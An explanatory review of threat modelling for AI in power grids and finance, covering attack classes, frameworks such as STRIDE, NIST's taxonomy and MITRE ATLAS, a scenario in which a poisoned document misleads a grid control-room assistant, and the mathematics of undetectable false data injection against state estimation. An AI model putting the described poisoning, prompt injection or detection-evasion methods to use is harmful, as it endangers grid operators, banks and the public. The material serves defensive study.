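# Threat modelling for AI systems that control energy grids and financial systems: the attacks studied and the gaps that remain

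## Where AI is used in power grids and finance

Threat modelling means writing down in advance what a system must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers know and can access, and what harm an attack would cause. Engineers have long done this for ordinary software. Power companies and financial firms now need to do it for artificial intelligence too, because they use AI to forecast demand, spot failing equipment, score loan applicants, stop fraudulent payments and inform trades. An attacker who misleads one of these models might cause an outage or a financial loss without breaking into the systems that use its output. How much harm this does depends mostly on how the output is used and whether a person reviews it first.

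Most AI in both sectors is fairly narrow machine learning. A program finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict one quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Language models, which take in and produce text, came into use later. A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over several steps.

### How a grid keeps supply and demand equal

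The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generators must always produce as much as customers consume plus what the wires lose. Generators on a connected network turn in step, and the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, treats such a network as one large machine whose speed is its frequency, normally 60 hertz there. Too much supply speeds the machine up and too little slows it down, so the frequency shows whether generators are producing the right amount.

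Several layers of control hold the level steady. The inertia of the spinning machines resists the first change. Within seconds, governors (speed controllers on the generators) raise output if frequency is low and cut it if frequency is high. A control centre then corrects what remains. It belongs to a balancing authority, the organisation responsible for matching supply and demand in one area, and it steers by a number called the area control error. Leaving out small corrections,

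ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here B, the frequency bias, is a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz that sets how much help the area should give its neighbours when frequency drifts. Suppose B is −100, the area has scheduled no exchange with its neighbours, and it is importing 50 megawatts while frequency stands at 59.98 hertz. The error is −50 − 20 = −70, so generators in the area should produce 70 megawatts more. A computer repeats this calculation every few seconds and automatically sends the generators new targets. The loop contains no AI, but it already depends on accurate meter readings.

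Four slower or more local functions operate around that loop. Forecasting estimates demand and wind and solar output hours or days ahead. Dispatch uses these forecasts to choose which generators run and how hard, keeping the cost as low as possible without overloading the lines.

State estimation computes the most likely condition of the whole grid from noisy and incomplete measurements. At a substation where one line brings power in, two lines carry it out and none is used on site, the meters might read 100 megawatts in, and 62 and 41 out. Ignoring losses, these readings cannot all be right, because the outflows add up to 103. If the three meters are equally reliable, the best estimate is 101 in, and 61 and 40 out, which minimises the sum of the squared corrections. A real estimator does this for thousands of points at once. Bad-data detection then flags measurements that disagree with the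 estimated state, such as a reading of 10 in place of 62, which would leave a gap too large for small corrections to close.

Protection is the fastest of the four and the most local. A relay monitors the current and voltage on one line or transformer and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault. This saves the equipment but diverts the power that the line was carrying onto other lines. If those overload in turn, the result is a cascading failure, in which each failure shifts stress to other parts and causes further failures.

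### Where AI sits in the grid, and how much it controls

Engineers often describe industrial systems using the Purdue model, which divides them into levels, from the physical equipment up to the office network. The lower levels consist of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies describe where AI fits in this model.

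| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical or possible AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including stores of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
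| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of OT and office data for signs of attack |

In this scheme, predictive models typically belong at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the company has exported from the OT network. This arrangement provides some safety because the models close to the equipment have narrow outputs, such as a number or an alarm, while the models that accept free text from many sources are several steps away from a breaker.

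The separation is already less clean than the table suggests. In its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, demonstrated an assistant that answers plain-English questions about live grid alarms and has recently begun to suggest basic actions. EPRI keeps the operational data apart from the language model. A second EPRI tool uses a group of agents for grid planning studies. An engineer states the objective, the assistant drafts a scope of work for approval, and the agents then run batches of simulations and write up the results. Neither tool operates equipment, but the first gives grid operators a language model to consult, which in practice places it well below level 4.

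Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory sort grid uses of AI by task in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*. Detection covers faults, failing equipment and intrusions, while prediction covers demand, renewable output and equipment failure. Much of the control and optimisation work they describe is still research, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for battery dispatch or switching, and neural networks that imitate slow dispatch calculations, sometimes with a physics-based check on each proposed action before it takes effect. They write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation.

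In some places, AI already controls grid equipment automatically. The Idaho paper's main example is a Louisiana utility whose system uses smart-meter data to predict transformer failures, reroutes power automatically and isolates problems. The system reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes. The paper also describes fire-risk models near power lines whose warnings can trigger a shutdown of the line. These are local actions on distribution networks, the low-voltage end of the grid, and a wrong one would usually cut power to a neighbourhood. Frequency control, by contrast, affects a whole region. Xie's review, *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, states that reinforcement-learning agents now regulate frequency and voltage in real time, but it also finds that studies still rely heavily on offline accuracy and limited simulations.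 The Idaho paper's more cautious description seems the better guide to what operators run today.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as decision support that gives staff real-time insights and recommendations. Six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States exchanged information in September 2024, and most were exploring AI in operations, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024).

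Adoption percentages for utilities are scarce and come from consultancies. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports fast growth in forecasting, asset intelligence and planning, but limited use in real-time autonomous control. The main contrary evidence comes from an S&P Global survey, in which energy companies have invested in agents faster than other industries and have put more weight on uses that need little or no human intervention. This finding concerns investment across energy companies and does not show that an agent runs any control room, but it does suggest that the present caution may not last.

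An AI demand forecast can affect physical equipment even when it is only advisory. If dispatch software uses the forecast as an input and generators follow the dispatch, a wrong forecast changes their output unless a person notices the error. Counting only autonomous AI systems therefore understates how much AI influences the grid.

### How markets, lending and payments work

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the offers to buy and to sell, sorted by price. Suppose the best offer to buy is for 500 shares at 99.98. A trader who must sell 500 shares immediately gets 99.98 for each, but one who must sell 5,000 uses up that offer and then has to accept lower ones, so the sale itself lowers the price.

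Market makers are firms that offer to both buy and sell shares and earn the gap between the two prices, 0.04 in this case, in return for the risk that the shares they hold lose value. When they cannot judge that risk, they widen the gap or withdraw, so fewer orders remain in the book and the same sale moves the price much further. In algorithmic trading, a program chooses the time, price or size of orders. Some programs only split a large order into smaller ones. Others trade on signals such as price movements or news, and a learned model may supply the signal while fixed rules place the order.

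Lenders use credit scoring to estimate the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, and they set a cut-off and an interest rate accordingly. Banks use fraud detection to score payments, often before the money leaves, and hold or block those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more legitimate payments. A payment is an instruction to reduce the balance of one account and increase that of another, followed by settlement, in which the banks pay each other what they owe. Instant payment systems complete this process in seconds, which leaves little time to catch a mistake.

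Financial models also learn from the results of their own decisions. A lender, for example, finds out only whether the applicants it accepted repay. This feedback is central to *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026). The survey divides the life of a financial model into three stages: training and updating, use, and operation with monitoring and feedback. It describes how a model's output triggers further automatic steps, such as blocking a transaction, approving credit or rebalancing a portfolio, and later returns as input. A small error can then persist through several rounds of retraining.

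### How far financial firms let AI act

Finance has better adoption figures than the power sector. The UK's central bank and its conduct regulator ran a fourth joint survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, against 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026); the regulators warn that changes in who responded limit the comparison. The detailed questions went to 105 firms, and their answers on agents show a steep drop as autonomy rises:

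| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest trading firms, also do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to the Financial Times, as cited in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

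Overall adoption is similar worldwide, but the figures are less specific about autonomy. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) finds that 81% of financial firms are adopting AI at some level and 52% are adopting agents, although more than half of these (29% of all firms) are still running pilots. Including pilots, adoption is 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. The most common uses are internal, such as process automation and software engineering.

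Estimates of AI adoption in finance depend heavily on which firms are sampled. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites both an early-2025 survey in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI and the regulators' figure of around 75% for 2024. Adoption was much higher among larger firms, so a survey that includes many small firms gives a lower figure. The higher figures are probably more useful for threat modelling, because a failure at a large bank spreads further.

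The figures above on autonomy cover only agents, but other AI systems in finance also act without a human. Fraud models, for example, have blocked card payments automatically for years. The 2024 UK survey asked about AI of all kinds, and The Stack, a technology news site, reported that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions, and 2% of use cases were fully autonomous. Zeng and colleagues describe pipelines that run with minimal human intervention, which fits fraud screening better than the typical AI system in a bank.

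Dependence on suppliers may matter as much as autonomy. DIGIT reports that third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rate as highly material, and that three companies account for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. This concentration allows common-mode failure, in which separate systems fail at the same time because they share a component, model or data source. For example, fifty banks that each require careful human approval can still make the same mistake if every approver receives the same faulty risk figure.

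### What the two sectors share, and where they part

Researchers can study grids and markets side by side because both react faster than people can follow, their parts are tightly coupled, and much of the reaction is automatic. A relay trips in milliseconds, and trading programs react to one another's orders even faster. In both systems, a protective response that is right for one participant can harm the rest, as when a breaker moves load onto a neighbouring line or a firm sells into a falling market. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is concerned that many agents reacting to similar information could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price).

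The sectors also overlap directly in electricity markets. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern grid as closely linked physical, information and market layers. Price forecasts inform bids and plant scheduling, so a corrupted forecast could cost money and leave the wrong generators running.

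The differences affect both the attacks and the defences. Power flows obey physical laws, which a defender can use to test whether a set of readings is possible. Prices have no such strict constraint, because a share is worth what buyers believe it is worth. A false rumour can move the price just as a true report would if enough people believe it. Company accounts must add up, which gives some check, but a forger can make false accounts add up too. An exchange can, however, halt trading for ten minutes to give people time to think, and it can sometimes cancel trades afterwards. A grid operator can disconnect customers to save the rest of the system, but must keep supply and demand balanced at all times and cannot reverse physical damage such as a burnt-out transformer.

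### The main attack classes

An attack class is a family of attacks that work by the same mechanism. Six of them recur in the research on both sectors.

- An evasion attack changes a model's input at the time of use so that its output is wrong, as when a fraudster shapes a payment to look ordinary. Developers respond by training on altered examples and by checking inputs against independent evidence.
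- Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or retrieves. Zeng and colleagues give the example of false labels in fraud records, and the first defence is to keep track of where data came from.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss it, so buyers need assurance about who trained the model and on what.
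- Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a language model's input and that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Since filters miss some cases, designers also limit what the model has permission to do.
- False data injection alters measurements so that a system acts on a wrong picture of the world. Bad-data detection catches crude versions, and authenticated measurements make the attack harder to mount.
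- Feedback-loop manipulation disturbs a system whose outputs influence its later inputs, so that the disturbance grows. Limits on the size and speed of automatic responses dampen it.

The attack classes overlap. A forged reading that misleads a neural-network forecast is both false data injection and evasion, and it also becomes poisoning if the company later retrains the model on it. False data injection can also target systems without AI, such as an ordinary state estimator or the calculation of area control error.

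All six differ from attacks that use AI as a tool, such as a language model that writes convincing fraudulent emails or finds flaws in a bank's software, because the target of those attacks may contain no AI. Some attacks belong to both groups. For example, a faked video that defeats an automated identity check uses one model to fool another. Surveys tend not to separate the two groups. DIGIT reports that 57% of UK respondents rate the present risk of "AI-related cyber threats" exploited at scale as high or severe, and that 80% do so for the next one to three years, but an executive could have had either kind in mind. Zeng and colleagues argue that security research for finance mostly treats AI as a means of defence and pays too little attention to AI as a target. A bank with an excellent AI intrusion detector may still have a credit model that is open to poisoned data.

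## How analysts write threat models for these systems

Expert analysis is often the only evidence available before a system is built. Specialists study the design, compare it with past attacks and work out what could go wrong, without testing a live control room or payment network. They usually record the result as a threat model with seven parts: assets, adversary, goal, knowledge, access, constraints and consequence.

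### The parts of a threat model

In a threat model for a bank's fraud-scoring model, the assets are the customers' money, the bank's ability to pay on time and the private records used to score payments. The adversary might be a criminal group, a dishonest employee or someone who has broken into a supplier. The threat model also includes the adversary's goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts goals against predictive models into three groups: disrupting the service (availability), making it give wrong answers (integrity) and extracting restricted information (privacy). A thief who wants a stolen payment to pass is attacking integrity, while someone who makes the model block thousands of honest payments is attacking availability, which requires a different defence.

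The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and can at most submit inputs and watch the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Suppose a toy fraud model gives a payment one point for each full £1,000 and two more if the recipient is new, and blocks it at five points. A white-box attacker knows that any payment under £3,000 to a new recipient will pass. A black-box attacker has to find the limit by trial and error, and each blocked attempt gives the bank a chance to notice. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test defences against the worst case, so the success rates of these attacks may overstate what an outsider could do.

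Access is separate from knowledge, since a person can understand a model completely and still be unable to change it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six kinds of access: control over training data, labels, model parameters, source code and inputs at the time of use, and the ability to query the model. A backdoor attack usually needs two of these, because the attacker must plant a trigger during training and later present it to the model. A bank that guards its training data therefore makes backdoors harder to plant, even though any customer can submit a payment that might contain a trigger.

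Constraints are the things the attacker cannot change or must not disturb. A fraudster can choose the size and time of a payment but not the age of the victim's account. An attacker who alters grid measurements must keep them consistent with one another, or bad-data detection will flag them. A threat model that omits these constraints makes the attack look easier than it is.

The analyst finds the consequence by following the error beyond the model. A wrong fraud score, for example, loses money only if the payment leaves before anyone checks it. Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2024), in *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, reviewed work on systems that join computers to physical equipment. They note that a breach in these systems often degrades the service gradually before it fails, which gives defenders time to step in.

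### Checklists: STRIDE and the NIST taxonomy

STRIDE, a checklist Microsoft developed for software, helps analysts avoid overlooking threats. Its name stands for spoofing (a false identity), tampering, repudiation (an action that nobody can trace to its author), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws how data flows through the system, marks the boundaries where data passes between parts with different levels of trust, and checks for all six threats at each boundary.

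The method is quick and popular. Huang and colleagues compared eleven modelling papers, four of which use it. They also find that it fits physical systems poorly, because an accurate data-flow diagram may be impossible to draw and the method's six categories do not cover physical effects such as an overheated transformer.

Threat models need further changes to cover AI. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering also covers contaminated training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions. The framework also ranks threats by a risk score, which helps a team decide what to fix first but does not measure how often attacks occur. An older framework of the same name, by Mauri and Damiani, had no severity scores, according to *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on rating AI risks.

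The NIST taxonomy covers the model itself in more detail. It links each attack class to the goal it serves and the capability it requires, and describes the known defences and their limits. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography, so people adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. The taxonomy leaves out failures without an attacker, the question of how much risk is acceptable, and ordinary cyberattacks on the surrounding computers, so an analyst who used it alone on a grid forecast might find poisoned weather data but miss a stolen password.

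### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree shows how the steps of an attack combine, whereas a checklist produces separate threats. The analyst puts a harm at the top and works backwards. If the harm is that generators receive a wrong target, one branch might be a false demand forecast and another a false meter reading, either of which is enough to cause it. In the forecast branch, the attacker may have to both corrupt the weather data and get the result past a human check, so stopping either step blocks that branch. An attack graph extends this idea to a network in which many routes share steps. Software can list the routes, and a defender can then look for a single step whose removal blocks several of them.

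*LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids* (Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) argues that graph methods mostly follow connections and do not account for physical impact. A short route to an unimportant substation can look as serious as a short route to a vital one.

### Catalogues of what attackers do

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains catalogues of attackers' behaviour. Each one groups techniques (how attackers act) under tactics (why they do it). The catalogue for industrial equipment, ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems, grew out of the cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. Two of its tactics are specific to such equipment: impairing process control and inhibiting response functions (preventing alarms and safety systems from working). The current version has 12 tactics and 78 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates*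 (2026).

Alexander, Belisle and Steele (2020), in *MITRE ATT&CK® for Industrial Control Systems*, explain that the catalogue concentrates on Purdue levels 0 to 2 and draws mainly on public incident reports. This steers defenders towards attacks that have already happened. The catalogue has gaps because most incidents never become public, and an attack on a machine-learned grid forecast may get no entry until someone has carried one out. It does include some published research on attacks not yet seen in use. In the October 2026 release, MITRE added AI-related techniques to its catalogue for office networks, while the new industrial techniques concerned running malicious code and communicating with compromised equipment.

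MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems. Its latest expansion added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with contributors including Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and Siemens (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), ATLAS is strongest on prompt injection, poisoned retrieval data, tampering with models before delivery, and abuse of trust between agents. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, so readers can tell a laboratory result from an attack in the field. For example, "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). ATLAS does not score severity. An analyst studying a control-room assistant would probably need ATLAS for how an attacker reaches the assistant and the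 industrial catalogue for what then happens to the equipment, and would have to combine the two manually.

For finance, the closest equivalent is MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, which *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) describes as a model built from real fraud incidents. The framework adds two tactics: positioning, in which fraudsters prepare accounts or data after getting in, and monetisation, in which they turn stolen assets into usable money. Every incident in it must include a digital technique such as phishing or unauthorised access, so it would probably not cover a trader who misled a pricing model with genuine orders.

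### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers start from the harm and give less weight to the attacker. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe: it is not given when needed, it is given when it is harmful, it is given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it is applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst identifies what could cause each of these.

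A command to disconnect a power line for repair is harmless on most days but dangerous when the neighbouring line is already out. An operator might still give it because of a forged reading, an outdated manual, a model's mistake or tiredness. Checking the neighbouring line before the breaker opens guards against all four causes. STPA is useful for AI because it starts from the dangerous command rather than its cause, and an AI's errors can look the same whether or not an attacker caused them. However, it reveals little about how an attacker would get in, and it is harder to apply to a market, where many firms act independently and no one controls the whole.

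Huang and colleagues recommend using two older safety techniques, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis. Fault trees work backwards from a failure, as attack trees do, while failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from each component that could fail.

### A corrupted document in a grid control room

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes a scenario for testing how well such methods connect the parts of an event. A transmission operator, the company that runs the high-voltage lines, uses a supplier's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise staff. The assistant retrieves text from manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, suppliers' notices and internal procedures.

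An adversary corrupts one of these sources. During a stressful period, the assistant recommends a diagnostic or switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The person on duty has little time, incomplete information and too many alarms, and accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure. The action may put more stress on neighbouring systems by changing protection settings or the assumptions behind dispatch. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery.

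A list organised by attack type splits this event into several entries. The corrupted document counts as data poisoning or prompt injection, the route through a supplier as a supply-chain compromise, and the misled employee as operator deception. A list organised by life-cycle stage splits it into data integrity before deployment, integration, and monitoring afterwards. Each part may belong to a different team, so the document filter, the supplier audit and the staff training could all pass review while nobody checks whether a bad recommendation can reach a breaker.

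Thapa and colleagues instead use five "risk dynamics", which are recurring ways in which AI changes the security of infrastructure.

| Risk dynamic | Its part in the scenario | Defences they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | AI helps the adversary target the manipulation | Faster detection; tests against realistic adversaries |
| Infiltration pathways | The adversary corrupts a source that the assistant retrieves | Checks on the origin of data and models; control of updates |
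| Cross-system propagation | Other tools and linked processes reuse the wrong information | Maps of dependencies; limits on autonomy |
| Control authority | A hurried operator accepts advice that is hard to check | A restricted set of actions; safe fallback procedures |
| Response capacity | Diagnosis is slow, and it is unclear whether supplier or operator is responsible | Staff training; incident plans written for AI |

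Reading the rows together shows how the problems connect. The corrupted source matters because a hurried person trusts it, and the mistake spreads because other tools use the same source. An analyst who sees this chain can choose where to break it. For example, independently checking the grid's condition before any switching action could prevent the harm even if nobody found the corrupted document.

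The scheme's first dynamic adds little here, because the adversary in the story doesn't need to use AI. Thapa and colleagues compare their scheme with lists that sort threats by direction of attack, security property, life-cycle stage or type of attacker, but attack graphs and STPA also follow chains, and either would probably have revealed much of the same sequence. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the five dynamics in advance may have biased their findings and that evidence on spread between systems is sparse, with only 23 of their sources addressing it. The scenario is an illustration, so it cannot show how often a real assistant would repeat the corrupted advice or a real operator would accept it.

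### Why a plausible route is not yet a risk estimate

Expert analysis can show that each step of an attack is possible given the system's design, which is enough to justify a cheap safeguard or a test. It does not establish how likely the attack is or how much harm it would do, and the risk depends on both.

Analysts can assign probabilities to the steps in an attack tree, but they rarely know whether the steps are independent. Suppose an attack needs two steps, with chances of 20% and 10%. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. If a single stolen password makes both possible, the figure could be as high as 10%. The starting probabilities are usually judgements, because incident catalogues cannot supply them when most incidents stay secret and attackers change their methods once defenders block a route.

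An analyst's failure to find an attack route is weak evidence that a system is safe. Huang and colleagues found that most published threat models assume simple attacks, while real attacks can combine several people, paths and layers of a system. Analysts also tend to write threat models during design, but the equipment may then run for many years while attackers' methods keep changing.

Analysts need a simulation or a testbed to estimate how much harm an attack would do. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) compares the options for power grids. Testbeds with real equipment are accurate but expensive and hard to rearrange. Software testbeds are cheaper and make experiments easier to repeat, but they are only as accurate as their model of the grid.

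### Attack paths proposed by language models

Elshazly and colleagues combined expert-style analysis with simulation. They took a standard test network with 14 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect) and added a layer of communication routers linked to the buses. They gave this layout, as structured text, to three small language models from 2024. Each model wrote STRIDE reports, matched the threats to ATT&CK techniques, ranked the most critical routers and buses, and proposed paths from a router to an important bus.

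The models did not see the simulation that served as the yardstick. In it, the researchers made each router or bus n fail in turn, followed the resulting cascade and scored the damage:

I(n) = w₁ × (share of demand cut off) + w₂ × (efficiency lost in the power network) + w₃ × (efficiency lost in the communication network)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of damage counts. Without the threat reports, about a third of the models' top three routers matched the simulation's top three. With the reports, 66% to 100% matched, depending on the model. For buses, the match between the models' top seven and the simulation's reached about 85%, but random choices would match 50% on average because seven is half of the 14 buses.

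Agreement on complete paths was lower. The best model produced exactly the same path as the reference method, with every step in the same order, up to 48% of the time. The reference paths are not simulated attacks either. An algorithm built them using the score

F(n) = λR(n) + (1 − λ)I(n)

where R is cyber risk, I is the simulated damage, both rescaled to a common range, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers calculated R from STRIDE and ATT&CK reports, the same frameworks that guided the language models, so some of the agreement may come from shared assumptions. One such assumption is that elevation of privilege has a weight of 1.0 and denial of service only 0.5. On a grid, losing a protective relay at the wrong moment could well be worse than an intruder gaining extra permissions.

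The language models took 40 to 90 seconds per path, while the reference method took about 350, roughly half of it on the cascade simulation. If this speed advantage holds on large grids, engineers could use language models to shortlist paths for full simulation and decide which routers to protect first. So far the evidence comes from one tiny network. Averaging over 1,000 runs makes the result for that network more reliable, but cannot show whether the method works on another. The network's layout has also been public since at least 1993, so it may have been in the models' training data. Newer models might well do better on paths, but I(n) would still measure only the damage once a router or bus has failed, leaving out the chance that an attacker could make it fail.

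## Mathematical results on false measurements in power grids

False data injection is the best-studied attack class in power grids, and researchers can determine mathematically whether bad-data detection would catch a given version of it. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker who knows a grid's layout and controls the right meters can mislead state estimation without triggering an alarm. Engineers had designed bad-data detection for faulty meters, including several that fail together. They assumed that bad readings would disagree noticeably with the estimated state, as readings from broken meters usually do, but an attacker can choose errors that avoid this disagreement.

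### The estimate and the test

The proof uses the DC power flow model, which despite its name is a simplified description of an alternating-current grid. It ignores losses and differences in voltage level. The power on a line then equals the difference in voltage angle between its ends (how far the voltage wave at one end lags behind the wave at the other) divided by the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. This makes the meter readings a linear function of the angles:

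z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown angles (the state of the grid) and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H converts angles into expected readings, and it depends on which lines connect which nodes and on their reactances. A grid normally has more meters than unknown angles. State estimation minimises the squared corrections, as in the earlier substation example, but gives more weight to accurate meters:

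x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix containing 1/σ² for each meter, where σ is the typical size of that meter's error. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the gap between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. Bad-data detection adds up the squared residuals, scaled by each meter's accuracy, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold τ:

J = Σ(rᵢ/σᵢ)² > τ

If the errors are random and normally distributed, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the operator can choose τ to give a known rate of false alarms. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but takes more staff time. If J exceeds τ for 5% of untampered sets of readings and a new set arrives every ten seconds, the control room gets more than 400 false alarms a day.

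### Why some errors leave the residual unchanged

Suppose an attacker adds an error a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of n numbers. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by c, but the residual, and therefore J, is unchanged. Readings that would have passed the test still pass, however large c is.

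This works because Hc is the change the meters would show if the state of the grid had moved by c. The altered readings therefore match a possible state of the grid, though not its actual one. A better residual test cannot detect the alteration if it uses the same readings and H. The operator needs something more, such as another measurement, an expectation about which states are likely, or a change in H that the attacker does not know about.

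### A grid with three nodes

Three lines, each with a reactance of 1, join three nodes in a triangle. A generator at node 1 supplies customers at node 3, both directly and through node 2, which has no generators or customers. Flows are in units of 100 megawatts, so 0.10 means 10 megawatts.

Each line has a reactance of 1, so its flow equals the angle difference between its ends. The angle difference between nodes 1 and 3 must be the same by either route, so the flows on lines 1-2 and 2-3 must add up to the flow on line 1-3. The table uses a typical error σ of 0.005 for each meter. Three readings and two unknown angles leave one degree of freedom, so a threshold of 3.84 gives false alarms 5% of the time.

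| Readings | Line 1-2 | Line 2-3 | Line 1-3 | J | Estimated demand at node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| One false reading | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 33 | 0.35 |
| Two false readings that agree | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |

Changing only the third reading throws the sum off by 0.05. The estimator spreads this mismatch evenly over the three lines, so each residual is about 0.017 in size and J is far above the threshold. The operator can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault. Changing the same reading by up to about 0.017 would normally keep J below the threshold.

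In the last row, the attacker adds Hc with c = (0, 0.05), which shifts the estimated angle at node 3 but not at node 2. The readings agree exactly, and the operator sees 40 megawatts of demand when the actual demand is 30.

The sum rule in this triangle is a case of a general result. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proved that when the readings are line flows in the DC model, the residual test checks only whether the flows multiplied by the reactances sum to zero around each loop in the grid. One of the paper's test grids has 118 nodes, 186 lines and 69 independent loops, which leaves 117 independent ways to alter the readings without changing the residual. The test does not check the reading on a line that belongs to no loop, such as a single line to a remote town.

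Meters at the nodes add more checks. In the triangle, the false readings show 0.10 entering node 2 and 0.15 leaving it, which is impossible if the node has no generator. An attacker could also pass this check with readings of 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25, but would have to alter all three meters.

### What the attacker must know and reach

The theorem relies on strong assumptions about the attacker's knowledge of the grid and access to its meters. In the longer journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that a grid's configuration changes often, through maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in protected substations.

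Later research weakened the assumption that the attacker already knows H. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) traces a line of work that estimates the structure of H from recorded measurements, first with classical statistics and later with neural networks. Researchers call these attacks blind because the attacker starts without a model of the network. The loop theorem shows that, to be able to produce every undetectable error, an attacker needs to learn only which lines form loops and the relative reactances of the lines in those loops.

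The paper with that theorem calls blind attacks the most realistic threat to modern grids because they require so little information. This seems too strong, since its reconstruction method uses a history of flows on every line, and an intruder with such wide access might be able to steal the network model as well.

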